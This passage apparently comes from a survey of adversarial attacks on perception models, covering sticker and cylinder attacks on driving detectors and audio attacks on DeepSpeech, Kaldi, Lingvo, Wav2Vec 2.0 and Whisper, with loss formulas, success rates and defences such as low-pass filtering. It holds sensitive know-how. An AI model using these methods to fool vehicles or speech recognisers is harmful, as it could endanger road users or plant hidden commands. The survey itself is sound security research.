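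In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) optimised black and white stickers over many views, using photographs of real signs and synthetic changes. The stickers made a classifier mistake a stop sign for the chosen class in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) then ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs in all the pictures, and detected them about as well as real signs in the videos.

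Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to cropping. The classifier had received a crop of the sign, resized to 32 × 32 pixels. They suspected that a tight crop had removed most of the effect of distance. A detector has to find its own box and never places it exactly, so the pattern appears at varying positions and sizes. They concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that could fool a detector. Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had fooled both detectors, including with physical objects, though this took large perturbations.

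*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) applied EOT to Faster R-CNN and changed the classification of all the proposed regions at once. The attack altered only the red area of a stop sign and left the lettering readable. In a car park, the researchers drove towards an altered sign and a real one standing side by side. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It recognised a sign designed to look like a person as a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames, reported a person in 190 and found nothing in the other 214. It never recognised the other two altered signs as stop signs, in 445 and 367 frames respectively.

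The signs did not transfer reliably to other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested their untargeted sign on seven of them, using 15 indoor photographs. Six found a stop sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh in 12.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted their earlier attack to YOLOv2. Their first perturbations failed when the sign moved within the image, much as Lu and colleagues had predicted, so they placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. They then filmed altered signs, starting 30 feet away and continuing until the sign left the picture, and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to measure how well the attack transferred. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign.

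| Detector | Alteration | Indoors (%) | Outdoors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Poster covering the sign | 85.6 | 72.5 |
| YOLOv2 | Two stickers | 85.0 | 63.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster covering the sign | 85.9 | 40.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Two stickers | 58.9 | 18.9 |

Eykholt and colleagues give no figures for an unaltered sign, so the detector might have missed the sign in some of these frames anyway. Their Faster R-CNN also reported a sign only at 80% confidence or higher, which makes signs easier to hide than the 30% threshold Chen and colleagues used. Even so, both sets of tests show that a physical pattern can fool a detector over a range of distances. Because the attacks transfer weakly, an attacker may need a close copy of the detector.

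### Objects that disrupt a car's view from above

Many newer driving systems combine images from several cameras into one overhead map of the surroundings, called a bird's-eye view, and detect objects on that map. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) attacks such detectors with a patterned cylinder, about two metres tall, that stands near other vehicles without touching them. The same cylinder works in many scenes, so it is a physical universal perturbation.

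The attack's loss has three parts. The first lowers the detector's confidence where real vehicles stand, the second pushes the predicted boxes away from the true positions, and the third makes the map's internal features as different as possible from those of the unaltered scene. During optimisation, Li and colleagues rendered the cylinder into all six camera images with the correct perspective and hid any part that other objects would block.

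They tested the cylinders on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, and used plain grey cylinders as a control. The table shows the mAP in per cent.

| Detector | No cylinders | Grey cylinders | Adversarial cylinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 30.86 | 27.54 | 15.97 |
| BEVDet4D | 31.38 | 28.83 | 18.38 |
| BEVFormer | 37.03 | 35.20 | 20.97 |

These tests used up to 15 cylinders per image, each 10 centimetres from a vehicle. A single cylinder has far less effect. When Li and colleagues put one adversarial cylinder at a random visible spot between 7 and 27 metres from the car, BEVDet's mAP was 24.33%, compared with 29.99% for a grey cylinder. With ten adversarial cylinders, mAP was 3.42%, compared with 21.47% for ten grey ones.

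Nearly all of the effect comes from the surface pattern. In a test that ignored occlusion, BEVDet's mAP was 26.25% with the grey cylinders. Optimising only their shape lowered it to 25.19%, while optimising only their colours lowered it to 13.57%. Transfer between detectors was again limited. Cylinders made for BEVDet reduced BEVFormer's mAP from 34.02% to 28.29%, but those made for BEVFormer itself reduced it to 16.52%.

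Li and colleagues also printed the pattern and photographed a real cylinder beside parked cars. They had only one camera, which they moved between six positions on a tripod, so the scene had to stay still. Their sample images show shifted bounding boxes, detections of vehicles that were not there, and a cylinder detected as two pedestrians. They describe the attack as effective in real-world deployments, but they give no success rate for the printed cylinder and did not test it from a moving car.

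### How a patch changes distant pixels

In one of these scenes, the cylinder was in view of the right-hand camera but disrupted detections on the left, where the left-hand camera couldn't see it. The survey of surveillance attacks also describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that makes a detector miss every object in a single image, wherever the patch is. Patches of this kind lowered YOLO's mAP from 65.70% to 0.02%.

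Segmentation models are vulnerable to the same effect because they also rely on context. PSPNet, for example, averages its features over the whole image and passes the result to every pixel. If a patch covers 2% of the image and drives the features there to 50 times their normal size, those features contribute about as much to the average as the rest of the image, and every pixel receives a distorted average. In a network without such averaging, a patch can only affect pixels whose receptive field, the area of the image that influences their output, includes part of the patch.

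Any poster hides what is behind it, so a patch attack on segmentation maximises the loss only over the pixels outside the patch. An attacker who wants to print the patch averages this loss over random transformations. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues still listed physical attacks on segmentation as an open question. Because a patch covers a small area, defenders can try to find and remove it, or prove that no patch below a certain size can hide an object.

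### From a misread frame to a failed system

Whether a missed stop sign makes a car run through a junction depends on how the car combines detections from successive frames. With the poster outdoors, YOLOv2 detected the stop sign in 27.5% of frames. If frames were independent, a car that stopped after a single detection in ten frames would stop about 96% of the time (1 − 0.725¹⁰), but a car that used the majority vote proposed by Lu and colleagues would stop only about 3% of the time. Consecutive frames show almost the same view, so the real probabilities would differ, but the choice of rule would still affect whether the car stops.

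A car that stops after a single detection could be made to brake for a stop sign that doesn't exist. In preliminary tests, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLOv2 falsely detected stop signs in 25 to 79% of the frames.

Driving systems can also track objects from frame to frame. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes an attack harder, but that carefully made adversarial examples still succeed. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether their signs could defeat a complete control system. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a real vehicle probably wouldn't use a general-purpose detector that also detects sports balls. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined how hiding an object affects the whole driving system.

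People may also notice the attack, because the physical attacks that worked best on detectors are plainly visible. Chen and colleagues thought a person would probably notice their signs but still read them correctly, so a human driver would stop and might report the sign. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), a review of a decade of research, however, describes adversarial perturbations as imperceptible and as a huge risk to automated driving.

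Tests of patches against surveillance cameras also differ from real use. Thys and colleagues treated recall as the share of alarms that would still go off, but they measured it on individual photographs. On video, an intruder appears in many frames, turns and moves the patch out of position, and a single detection may be enough to raise the alarm.

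## The attack on DeepSpeech and its successors: chosen transcripts, masked noise and playback through the air

The 2018 attack by Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser trained with the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, transcribe any recording as any chosen sentence. Houdini could reach only similar-sounding sentences. Carlini and Wagner's perturbation was faint but audible, and it stopped working when the recording was played through a loudspeaker. Researchers worked on both weaknesses over the next two years, using recognisers that newer systems have since largely replaced.

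### Computing a perturbation for a chosen sentence

DeepSpeech splits the audio into 50 frames per second and converts each frame into a short list of numbers describing its energy at different frequencies, much like one column of a spectrogram. A recurrent neural network then computes the probability of each character for every frame.

Houdini altered the spectrogram and then had to turn it back into sound. Carlini and Wagner alter the samples of the waveform directly, which requires a gradient through the conversion to frequencies. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, did the same for another recogniser and wrote out the derivative of each stage:

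1. Multiply each frame by a fixed window. The derivative is the window's value at that sample.
2. Apply the Fourier transform, which is a weighted sum of the samples for each frequency. The derivative is the weight.
3. Compute the squared magnitude a² + b² from the two components of each frequency. The derivatives are 2a and 2b.
4. Take the logarithm. The derivative is 1 / (a² + b²).

Stages 3 and 4 together make the features most sensitive at frequencies where the recording is quiet. If b is zero, their combined derivative is 2/a, so the same small change in a has 100 times as much effect when a is 1 as when a is 100.

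With t as the chosen sentence, the attack on DeepSpeech solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, t) subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

where dBₓ(δ) is the loudness of the perturbation relative to the recording and τ is a limit on it. The attacker starts with a generous limit. Once the recogniser outputs exactly t, the attacker lowers τ and continues from the current perturbation, until the search finds no further solution. Carlini and Wagner chose this shrinking bound because minimising the loudness directly tended to oscillate without converging.

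### How loud the perturbation is

Their decibel measure compares the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the recording:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20 · log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

If the speech peaks at 20,000 and the perturbation at 500, the perturbation's level relative to the speech is 20 · log₁₀(500 / 20,000), or about −32 dB. More negative values mean a quieter perturbation, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude. Because the measure uses only the peaks, a single click and a constant hiss can get the same value, and one loud word can lower the value even though the noise in the pauses is unchanged.

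Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences, and chose ten wrong target sentences for each. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, meaning that the transcript matched the target letter for letter. The mean distortion was −31 dB, or about 1/35 of the speech's peak, and 95% of distortions lay between −15 and −45 dB. One adversarial example took about an hour to compute on a single graphics card, though computing ten in parallel reduced this to a few minutes each.

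Each extra character in the target transcript required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder, so 50 more characters raise its amplitude by nearly 80%. Longer recordings were easier to attack, partly because the attacker can silence sounds that the target doesn't need. A perturbation quieter than −45 dB was enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing.

DeepSpeech can output at most one character per frame, so the target transcript can't exceed 50 characters per second of audio. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 15 characters per second. The attack reached the 50-character limit at a mean distortion of −18 dB. It also turned five-second clips of classical music into chosen sentences at −20 dB, but needed 20,000 iterations instead of at most 5,000.

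### A loss that ignores finished characters

The CTC loss keeps falling as the recogniser becomes more certain of characters that are already correct. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser outputs "ABCX", only the last letter has to change, but the optimiser also alters the audio to make the recogniser more certain of the A.

Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage. They take an example that the CTC attack has produced, read off the most probable character in each frame, and fix this alignment π as the new target. With yᵢ(k) for the network's score for character k in frame i, the loss for the frame is

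Lᵢ = max(max{yᵢ(k) : k ≠ πᵢ} − yᵢ(πᵢ), 0)

This is their loss for image classifiers, applied frame by frame, so a frame stops adding to the loss once its character is right. Each frame also gets its own weight cᵢ, because a single weight large enough for the hardest character would be needlessly large for the others. The second stage lowered the mean distortion from −31 to −38 dB, which cut its amplitude by more than half.

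The quieter examples are reliable only against a greedy decoder, which picks the most probable character in each frame. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the blank has a probability of 0.6 and the letter "a" has a probability of 0.4. A greedy decoder picks the blank twice and outputs nothing, although this alignment has a probability of 0.36. The other three alignments all spell "a" and have a total probability of 0.64, so a decoder that adds up alignments outputs "a". Against a beam-search decoder, which follows many alignments at once, these examples often came close to the target sentence without matching it.

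A single step of the fast gradient sign method could make a transcript wrong but could not produce a chosen sentence. The CTC loss fell at first along the initial gradient but soon levelled off, which Carlini and Wagner attribute to the frequency conversion and recurrent layers making the model too non-linear. This is further evidence against explaining adversarial examples by linearity alone.

### Hiding the noise under louder sounds

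A peak level does not account for frequency, but a loud sound makes fainter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression uses this effect, called masking, to discard parts of a recording that nobody would hear. An attacker can use masking to choose where to add noise.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, calculate a masking threshold for each short window of the recording, the level below which an added sound should be inaudible. They look for audible peaks in the spectrum that are the strongest within half a Bark, a unit that divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands. Each peak raises the threshold at nearby frequencies. By their formulas, a tone of 60 dB at 1,000 Hz hides sounds of up to about 52 dB at its own frequency, 32 dB one Bark higher (about 160 Hz) and 25 dB one Bark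 lower. Making the tone 20 dB louder raises the limit one Bark above it by about 27 dB, to 59 dB, so loud sounds mask disproportionately more of the frequencies above them.

Schönherr and colleagues use the threshold to restrict each gradient step. They attack Kaldi, a research toolkit in which a neural network estimates the probabilities of small units of sound and a graph search finds the most likely words. For every moment and frequency, they calculate how far the perturbation is below the threshold, add a tolerance λ, set negative results to zero and rescale the rest to between 0 and 1. They multiply the gradient by this factor, so the attack stops adding sound where no margin remains. A second factor gives more weight to moments and frequencies where the threshold is high.

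The table shows their results on speech after 500 iterations. They measured the word error rate (WER) against the attacker's sentence, so a low value means a successful attack. The last column shows how far the perturbation exceeds the threshold, averaged over all times and frequencies.

| Tolerance λ | WER against the target (%) | Excess over the threshold (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold used | 2.14 | 10.11 |
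| 40 dB | 11.07 | 6.53 |
| 20 dB | 36.43 | 5.49 |
| 0 dB | 138.21 | 3.05 |

The method does not strictly enforce the threshold. Even with no tolerance, the excess is 3 dB, because a change at one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies. These runs used forced alignment, a Kaldi tool that finds which timing of the target sentence best fits the recording. When Schönherr and colleagues instead spread the target evenly over the recording, the WER at a tolerance of 20 dB rose from 36.43% to 64.29%, and the excess rose too.

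Given up to 5,000 iterations and a tolerance of 40 dB, the attack produced the exact target in 98 of 100 random pairings of speech and text. Running 500 iterations on a ten-second recording took less than two minutes on a desktop processor, whereas the attack on DeepSpeech had needed an hour. Errors rose clearly when the target had more than about four speech sounds per second of audio, which limited its length.

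Qin and colleagues put the threshold into the loss instead:

minimise ℓ_net(x + δ, t) + α · mean over frequencies of max(perturbation level − threshold, 0)

The first term is the recogniser's loss for the target sentence. The second is zero wherever masking hides the perturbation and grows with every decibel above the masking threshold. Minimising both from the start worked badly, because a large perturbation is hard to get below the threshold while it also has to fool the network. They first use Carlini and Wagner's shrinking bound to find a small perturbation. Then they drop the bound and minimise the sum, raising α while the attack succeeds and lowering it when it fails. The final perturbation can have a higher peak than the one from the first stage and still be harder to hear.

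These attacks were against Lingvo, a speech recogniser that writes its transcript one token at a time, as Whisper does. Each target sentence was about as long as the original. All 1,000 attacks produced the exact target, whereas Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without an error.

### What listeners noticed

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online to compare their adversarial examples with Carlini and Wagner's and with unaltered recordings. The researchers asked them whether a recording contained any noise, whether two recordings were identical, and which of two sounded more natural.

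| Listeners who | Unaltered (%) | Carlini and Wagner (%) | Qin and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19 | 66 | 23 |
| Judged it identical to the unaltered one | 85 | 24 | 76 |
| Preferred the unaltered one in a pair | – | 82 | 66 |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. But when people could compare both versions, they preferred the unaltered recording 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A victim would rarely have the original, so the single-recording test is closer to a real attack.

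Schönherr and colleagues tested whether people could still understand the speech and whether they noticed the hidden sentence. In a soundproofed room, 22 listeners typed out what they heard. Their WER was 12.59% on unaltered recordings and 12.61% on adversarial ones, and nobody transcribed any of the hidden text, apart from short words such as "the" that also occurred in the original. In a second test, listeners scored sound quality from 0 to 100 and usually rated the original above the adversarial versions, which suggests that they could hear the noise. Versions made using the hearing threshold scored significantly higher than those made without it. Both tests used only examples that had succeeded within 500 iterations, so they may leave out harder cases that need more noise.

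Birdsong disguised the attack best, and listeners in one comparison often gave the altered clips more than 80 points. Speech is a poor carrier because the attack must also suppress the words already in the clip.

### What a room does to a recording

The examples described so far are given to the recogniser as audio files. When one is played through a loudspeaker instead, the speaker and microphone weaken or remove some frequencies, the room adds echoes, and both the equipment and the surroundings add noise. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too faint to affect the transcription of ordinary speech stopped their examples from producing the chosen transcripts. They could make an example withstand such noise by averaging over it during optimisation, but the perturbation then had to be about 10 dB louder.

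Researchers describe a room by its impulse response h, the sound that reaches the microphone after a single sharp click. The microphone receives the recording convolved with h, so every sample arrives repeatedly, with different delays and strengths. If a wall returns an echo 10 milliseconds late at 40% strength, the echo of a 50 Hz tone arrives half a cycle late and reduces the tone's amplitude to 60%. The echo of a 100 Hz tone arrives a full cycle late, in step with the tone, and raises its amplitude to 140%. Because echoes strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, they disrupt a perturbation that relies on an exact balance between frequencies. A real room has thousands of echoes, and moving the microphone changes them all.

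The remedy is expectation over transformation, the method that made printed signs work from many viewpoints:

minimise the average over h and w of ℓ_net(h ∗ (x + δ) + w, t)

Here ∗ is convolution and w is random noise. Random room responses take the place of the random viewpoints.

Qin and colleagues simulated 1,000 rooms for the optimisation and another 100 for testing. In the test rooms, neither Carlini and Wagner's examples nor Qin's masked examples ever produced the target transcript. Examples optimised for echo produced it 63% of the time, while Lingvo transcribed ordinary speech perfectly 31% of the time in the same rooms. Adding the masking loss reduced the success rate to about 50%, and the attack could not make 19% of the examples quieter while keeping them robust.

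The examples that were both masked and robust also lost most of their concealment. In a separate listening test, 83% of people heard noise in them, compared with 6% for unaltered recordings. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these examples did not fully work when played in a real room.

### Attacks that worked through a loudspeaker

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid voice commands in songs to attack Kaldi. They worked out which sequence of sound units Kaldi recognised in a spoken command, then changed the song until Kaldi's most probable units matched that sequence. For playback, they added random noise during optimisation to represent the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone, but did not model the room.

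When Kaldi received the songs as audio files, it recognised every word of every command, and the signal-to-noise ratio was between 14 and 18.6 dB. This ratio divides the song's average power, rather than its peak, by the perturbation's, so a higher value means a quieter perturbation. At 14 dB, the perturbation has about 4% of the song's power. When the songs were played from 1.5 metres away through three loudspeakers, the success rates, counted by word rather than by command, were 60 to 96%. A rate of 90% on a ten-word command could therefore mean that the same word failed every time and the full command was never recognised. The perturbation in the songs played through the air was also much stronger, with a signal-to-noise ratio below 2 dB, or roughly two thirds to three quarters of the song's power.

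About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the songs made for playback, but 40% thought the noise came from the speaker or sounded like a radio, and 2% attributed it to the song itself. No listener could identify any word of the commands. None of the songs fooled DeepSpeech, although some also worked on a commercial recogniser. When Yuan and colleagues applied Carlini and Wagner's attack to ten of their songs, the resulting audio fooled both Kaldi and DeepSpeech when fed in directly as files.

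Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, were the first to report an attack that worked on DeepSpeech through the air. They confined the perturbation to a middle band of frequencies that ordinary equipment reproduces, and optimised it to work on average across 615 impulse responses recorded in real surroundings, with random noise added. They hid three phrases of two or three words in two music clips, and played the results ten times over a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and ten times over a radio in the same room. For each of the six combinations of phrase and clip, they found an example that worked every time.

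That perfect record partly reflects how Yakura and Sakuma selected the examples. For each combination, they played 500 intermediate versions and reported the one with the least noise among those that had never failed. If all 500 had a true success rate of 80%, about six would still succeed in all of 20 independent plays by luck. They also tested in only one room, so the results are weak evidence of how often a finished example would work elsewhere.

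In their comparison, none of the three techniques worked alone. The frequency limit and random noise together were enough, but the signal-to-noise ratio was then about −4 dB, so the perturbation had more power than the music. Adding the room responses raised the ratio to 9.3 dB for a cello piece and 11.8 dB for a pop song, so the perturbation needed only about 1/22 and 1/36 as much power as it did without them. The song may have needed a weaker perturbation because parts of the singing already resembled sounds in the target phrase.

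In groups of 25 listeners, between 32 and 56% noticed something abnormal about a clip. Nobody heard the hidden phrase, and at most two people per clip picked it from a list of eight. Yakura and Sakuma call the examples almost unnoticeable, which is true of the phrase, but many listeners noticed the noise.

Later work relaxed some of the conditions. *Imperio* (2019) made its examples using varying simulated rooms and an optional hearing threshold, then played them to Kaldi in real rooms. Some worked without a direct line between speaker and microphone, and in rooms whose properties the attacker did not know. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) cites an attack that worked from up to 6 metres away. Its own method draws room responses at random during optimisation and is designed to keep the added sound inaudible.

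### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can't compute gradients can use a genetic algorithm. It starts with many copies of the recording, each with different random noise, and uses the model to score each copy against the target. It then keeps the copies that score best, combines them, changes some samples at random and repeats.

According to Yakura and Sakuma, Alzantot and colleagues used this method in 2018 against a model that only sorts clips into a set of command words. Taori and colleagues then attacked DeepSpeech by combining a genetic algorithm with estimated gradients, but could produce phrases of at most two words, even when the file was fed directly to the model. Both attacks need a score for how close the recording is to the target, which a transcript alone doesn't provide. Estimating gradients also takes many queries. One second of audio has 16,000 samples, so testing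 each sample separately takes 16,000 queries, whereas a white-box attacker gets the whole gradient from one backward pass.

### Speech that has not been spoken yet

*Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a patient whose request for medical help is transcribed as a statement that all is well. The attacks above can't do this to live speech, because they need the finished recording before they start. Attacks that use songs avoid this problem because the attacker prepares the songs in advance.

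Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, attack live speech by predicting it. Their system transcribes the first few seconds, a language model guesses the next words, and a generator uses the sound and the guess to compute three seconds of noise in about 0.6 seconds. With noise at 1% of the speech's power, the WER of Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser from 2020, rose from 2.05% to 35.63% in the strongest setting, about three times the WER under the previous best live attack. The attack is untargeted, so it can garble the transcript but not insert a chosen sentence. With no delay before the noise starts, it beat projected gradient descent (PGD) with access to the whole recording. A thorough search with more information should never do worse, so the PGD baseline was probably far from the strongest attack.

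## Attacks on Whisper and other large speech recognisers

OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 after training it on about 680,000 hours of labelled audio. It handles background noise and unfamiliar recordings well, but small adversarial perturbations still cause it to transcribe speech incorrectly. Because Whisper generates its transcript one token at a time, it is also vulnerable to attacks that have no close equivalent against DeepSpeech. For example, a short sound can make it end the transcript before the first word.

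### How writing token by token changes the attack

A recogniser trained with the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss treats its outputs for different frames as independent of each other once the audio is given. Huynh and colleagues point out that such a model can't learn which words tend to follow which. Whisper has an encoder, which turns the spectrogram of up to 30 seconds of audio into features, and a decoder, which writes the text. With x for the audio, the decoder gives each possible token at position m the probability

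P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The decoder starts from a few special tokens that don't represent speech. One marks the start of the transcript, another gives the language, and a third sets whether the model transcribes the speech or translates it into English. If the user doesn't specify the language, a multilingual Whisper model detects it. The model stops when it predicts an end-of-text token.

An attacker can have a large effect on the output by controlling any one of these tokens. To silence Whisper, the attacker only has to make the end token the most probable one at the first position, whereas silencing DeepSpeech on a ten-second recording requires making the blank the most probable token in nearly all of the 500 frames.

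### Robustness to natural noise and to computed noise

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, compared the effects of random noise and adversarial perturbations on Whisper. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) for untargeted attacks and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack for targeted ones. As a baseline, they attacked a SpeechBrain model with a similar architecture, trained only on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings far smaller than Whisper's training data. The table shows the word error rate (WER) in per cent for the baseline and four multilingual Whisper models. The decibel figures are signal-to-noise ratios.

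| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| Whisper tiny | 39 | 5.8 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 103 |
| Whisper small | 244 | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| Whisper medium | 769 | 1.5 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 49.5 |
| Whisper large | 1,550 | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 |

On the largest Whisper model, white noise as powerful as the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB) does about as much damage as a PGD perturbation with a ten-thousandth of the speech's power (40 dB). Whisper small makes far fewer errors than the SpeechBrain model under white noise, but almost as many under PGD. Larger Whisper models resist PGD better, so model size seems to help against this attack, although Whisper's extra training data did not.

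The targeted attack tried to make the model output one fixed sentence, and at first it worked poorly on Whisper. Olivier and Raj found that the first token was especially hard to change, probably because the model had only the audio to predict it from, while the preceding target words helped with later tokens. They therefore doubled the first token's weight in the loss. The attack then produced the exact sentence for 9 of 17 recordings on the small multilingual model and 14 of 17 on the large one, compared with all 17 on the SpeechBrain model.

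The multilingual models also needed louder perturbations. Olivier and Raj say they counted an attack as successful only above 30 dB, but they report an average of 26.6 dB for the large model, so they can't have applied this rule to every attack. With only 17 recordings, the differences between models are uncertain.

Whisper tolerates random noise, so one possible defence is to add such noise to the input. On the base model (74 million parameters), this cut the WER under the 35 dB attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised the WER on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

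### Attacking the language token

Olivier and Raj also attacked the language detector, which is an ordinary classifier. Thirty steps of PGD at 45 dB made Whisper medium detect the wrong language. The decoder then starts from the wrong language token. For languages with little training data, its output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the true and wrong languages.

The damage depended on how much training data Whisper had in the true language. For Armenian and Lithuanian, the WER rose above 100%. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian it could reach 75% or more, while for English and Italian it rose by 16 to 60 points. Olivier and Raj also trained a universal perturbation on ten sentences from each of seven languages to make Whisper detect Serbian. At almost 40 dB, it raised the WER by 20 to 40 points in every language they tested.

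The attack depends on automatic language detection, so it does not apply when a user sets the language by hand or uses an English-only version of Whisper, which has no language token.

### A short sound that mutes Whisper

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, trained a universal sound of 0.64 seconds that goes before the speech and makes Whisper output the end token at once. The speech itself stays unchanged. With a for the added sound, xⱼ for the jth training recording and ⊕ for joining the two, the attack solves

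minimise −Σⱼ log P(y₁ = end | a ⊕ xⱼ) subject to |aᵢ| ≤ 0.02

where 1 is the loudest value a sample can have. The loss involves only the first token, so the attacker needs neither a target sentence nor the correct transcript. At 16,000 samples per second, the attacker has just 10,240 numbers to optimise. Raina and colleagues found no sign of overfitting, and the sound worked as well on new recordings as on those used in training.

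They trained a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, and tested it on LibriSpeech. These sounds completely muted between 97.8% and 99.7% of the recordings, whereas a random sound of the same kind muted none. The recordings that weren't completely muted were mostly long, with two to four times as many words as the average, and their transcripts still lost a large share of the words. On three other collections of speech, including TED talks and BBC broadcasts, the same sounds muted at least 92% of the recordings.

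The sounds worked less reliably when Raina and colleagues switched Whisper from transcription to translation. They still muted more than 94% of recordings on the tiny model, but only 10.5% of French and 15.5% of Korean recordings on the medium one. The researchers judged from spectrograms that the sound was quieter than speech and probably resembled static. People could use it to hide hateful content from automatic moderation, or to keep their private speech from being transcribed.

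A sound trained on the tiny or medium model muted no recordings on models of other sizes. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end token having no real sound. Every model has to connect the word "zoo" with roughly the same audio, but each can connect the end token with something different. To test this, they measured how similar the end token's internal representation is to those of ordinary words, and compared the pattern across models.

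Their measurements only partly support the explanation. In four of the six pairs of multilingual models, the end token was consistent enough to meet their criterion for a transferable sound, yet none of the sounds they tested on those pairs transferred. A transferable sound might still exist that training on one model did not find. When they trained one sound on the English-only tiny, base and small models together, it muted over 98% of recordings on tiny and base but none on small.

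### Making the sound quieter, and filtering it out

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested how quiet and short an attacker could make the adversarial sound on Whisper's English-only tiny and small models. At a quarter of the original amplitude (12 dB quieter), the sound still muted 100% of recordings on tiny and 97.9% on small. At an eighth, it muted 74.2% and 9.4%. Shortening the quarter-amplitude sound to 0.4 seconds reduced the shares to 80.4% on tiny and 94.8% on small.

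Wong and Shen also tried a looser goal called partial suppression. The loss raises the end token's average probability over the first few positions, instead of requiring it at the first, so some words may appear before the transcript stops. On the tiny model, this made shorter sounds more effective. A 0.3-second sound muted 87.6% of recordings, compared with 37.6% under the original goal. On the small model it mostly failed, and they say training did not converge.

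Their claim that partial suppression also allows a much quieter sound is less convincing. They report a WER of 97% on the tiny model at a sixteenth of the original amplitude, but the transcripts were only about 10% shorter than without an attack. The BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences match the true text, fell only from 0.65 to 0.56, whereas it would be close to zero if nearly every word were wrong. Most of the results come from a single training run, so some of the odd values may be due to chance.

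A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, gave partial protection. On the tiny model, a filter with a 7 kHz cut-off reduced the share of muted recordings from 100% to 35%. A 7.5 kHz cut-off had almost no effect, and a 5.5 kHz cut-off reduced the share only to 68.5%, although it removes more of the added sound. Compressing the audio with mu-law coding, a method used in telephony, gave no protection.

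In a later test on the multilingual small model, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, found that a low-pass filter had a much stronger effect. The muting attack gave a WER of 99.52% without a defence and 7.52% with the filter, close to the 6.45% for clean speech through the same filter. The attacker did not prepare for the filter in either test. A low-pass filter has a simple gradient, so an adaptive attacker could train the sound through it and concentrate on the frequencies that remain. The results therefore show only that filtering stops the published sounds.

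### Predicting speech to attack it live

The muting sound suits live speech because the attacker can prepare it in advance. *Hearing the Unspoken*, the attack on Wav2Vec 2.0 that predicts what a speaker will say next, instead computes a new perturbation for each speaker. Xie and colleagues use the recogniser under attack to transcribe the first one to four seconds of speech, and Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict up to 15 more tokens. They trained the network that generates the noise on about 28,500 recordings to raise the recogniser's CTC loss. The highest WER, 35.63%, came after one second of listening with no delay before the noise started. A live attack can't avoid a delay, because the system needs about 0.6 seconds to compute the noise. The table shows the WER in per cent at three delays, averaged over the four listening times.

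| What the attacker uses | No delay | 0.5 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, transcript and predicted words | 27.9 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| Sound, transcript and actual next words | 17.9 | 16.2 | 18.1 |
| Sound only | 15.6 | 17.1 | 14.2 |
| Nothing (universal perturbation) | 13.8 | 13.9 | 12.2 |

With a realistic delay, the predicted words add only about 2 to 3 points to what the same generator achieves from sound alone. The second row also casts doubt on the idea that the predicted words help by anticipating the speech. When Xie and colleagues replaced them with the recogniser's own transcript of the next three seconds, the attack without a delay became much weaker. They conclude that the generator benefits from having any text, whether or not it is right. Each row comes from separately trained perturbations, so differences between training runs may also contribute to the differences between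 rows.

Perturbations made for Wav2Vec 2.0 did not work on Whisper. They raised the word error rate (WER) of HuBERT, which is similar in design to Wav2Vec 2.0, from about 2% to as much as 19%, but the WER of Whisper small stayed within about 1.5 points of its clean value of 4%.

### The dispute over transfer

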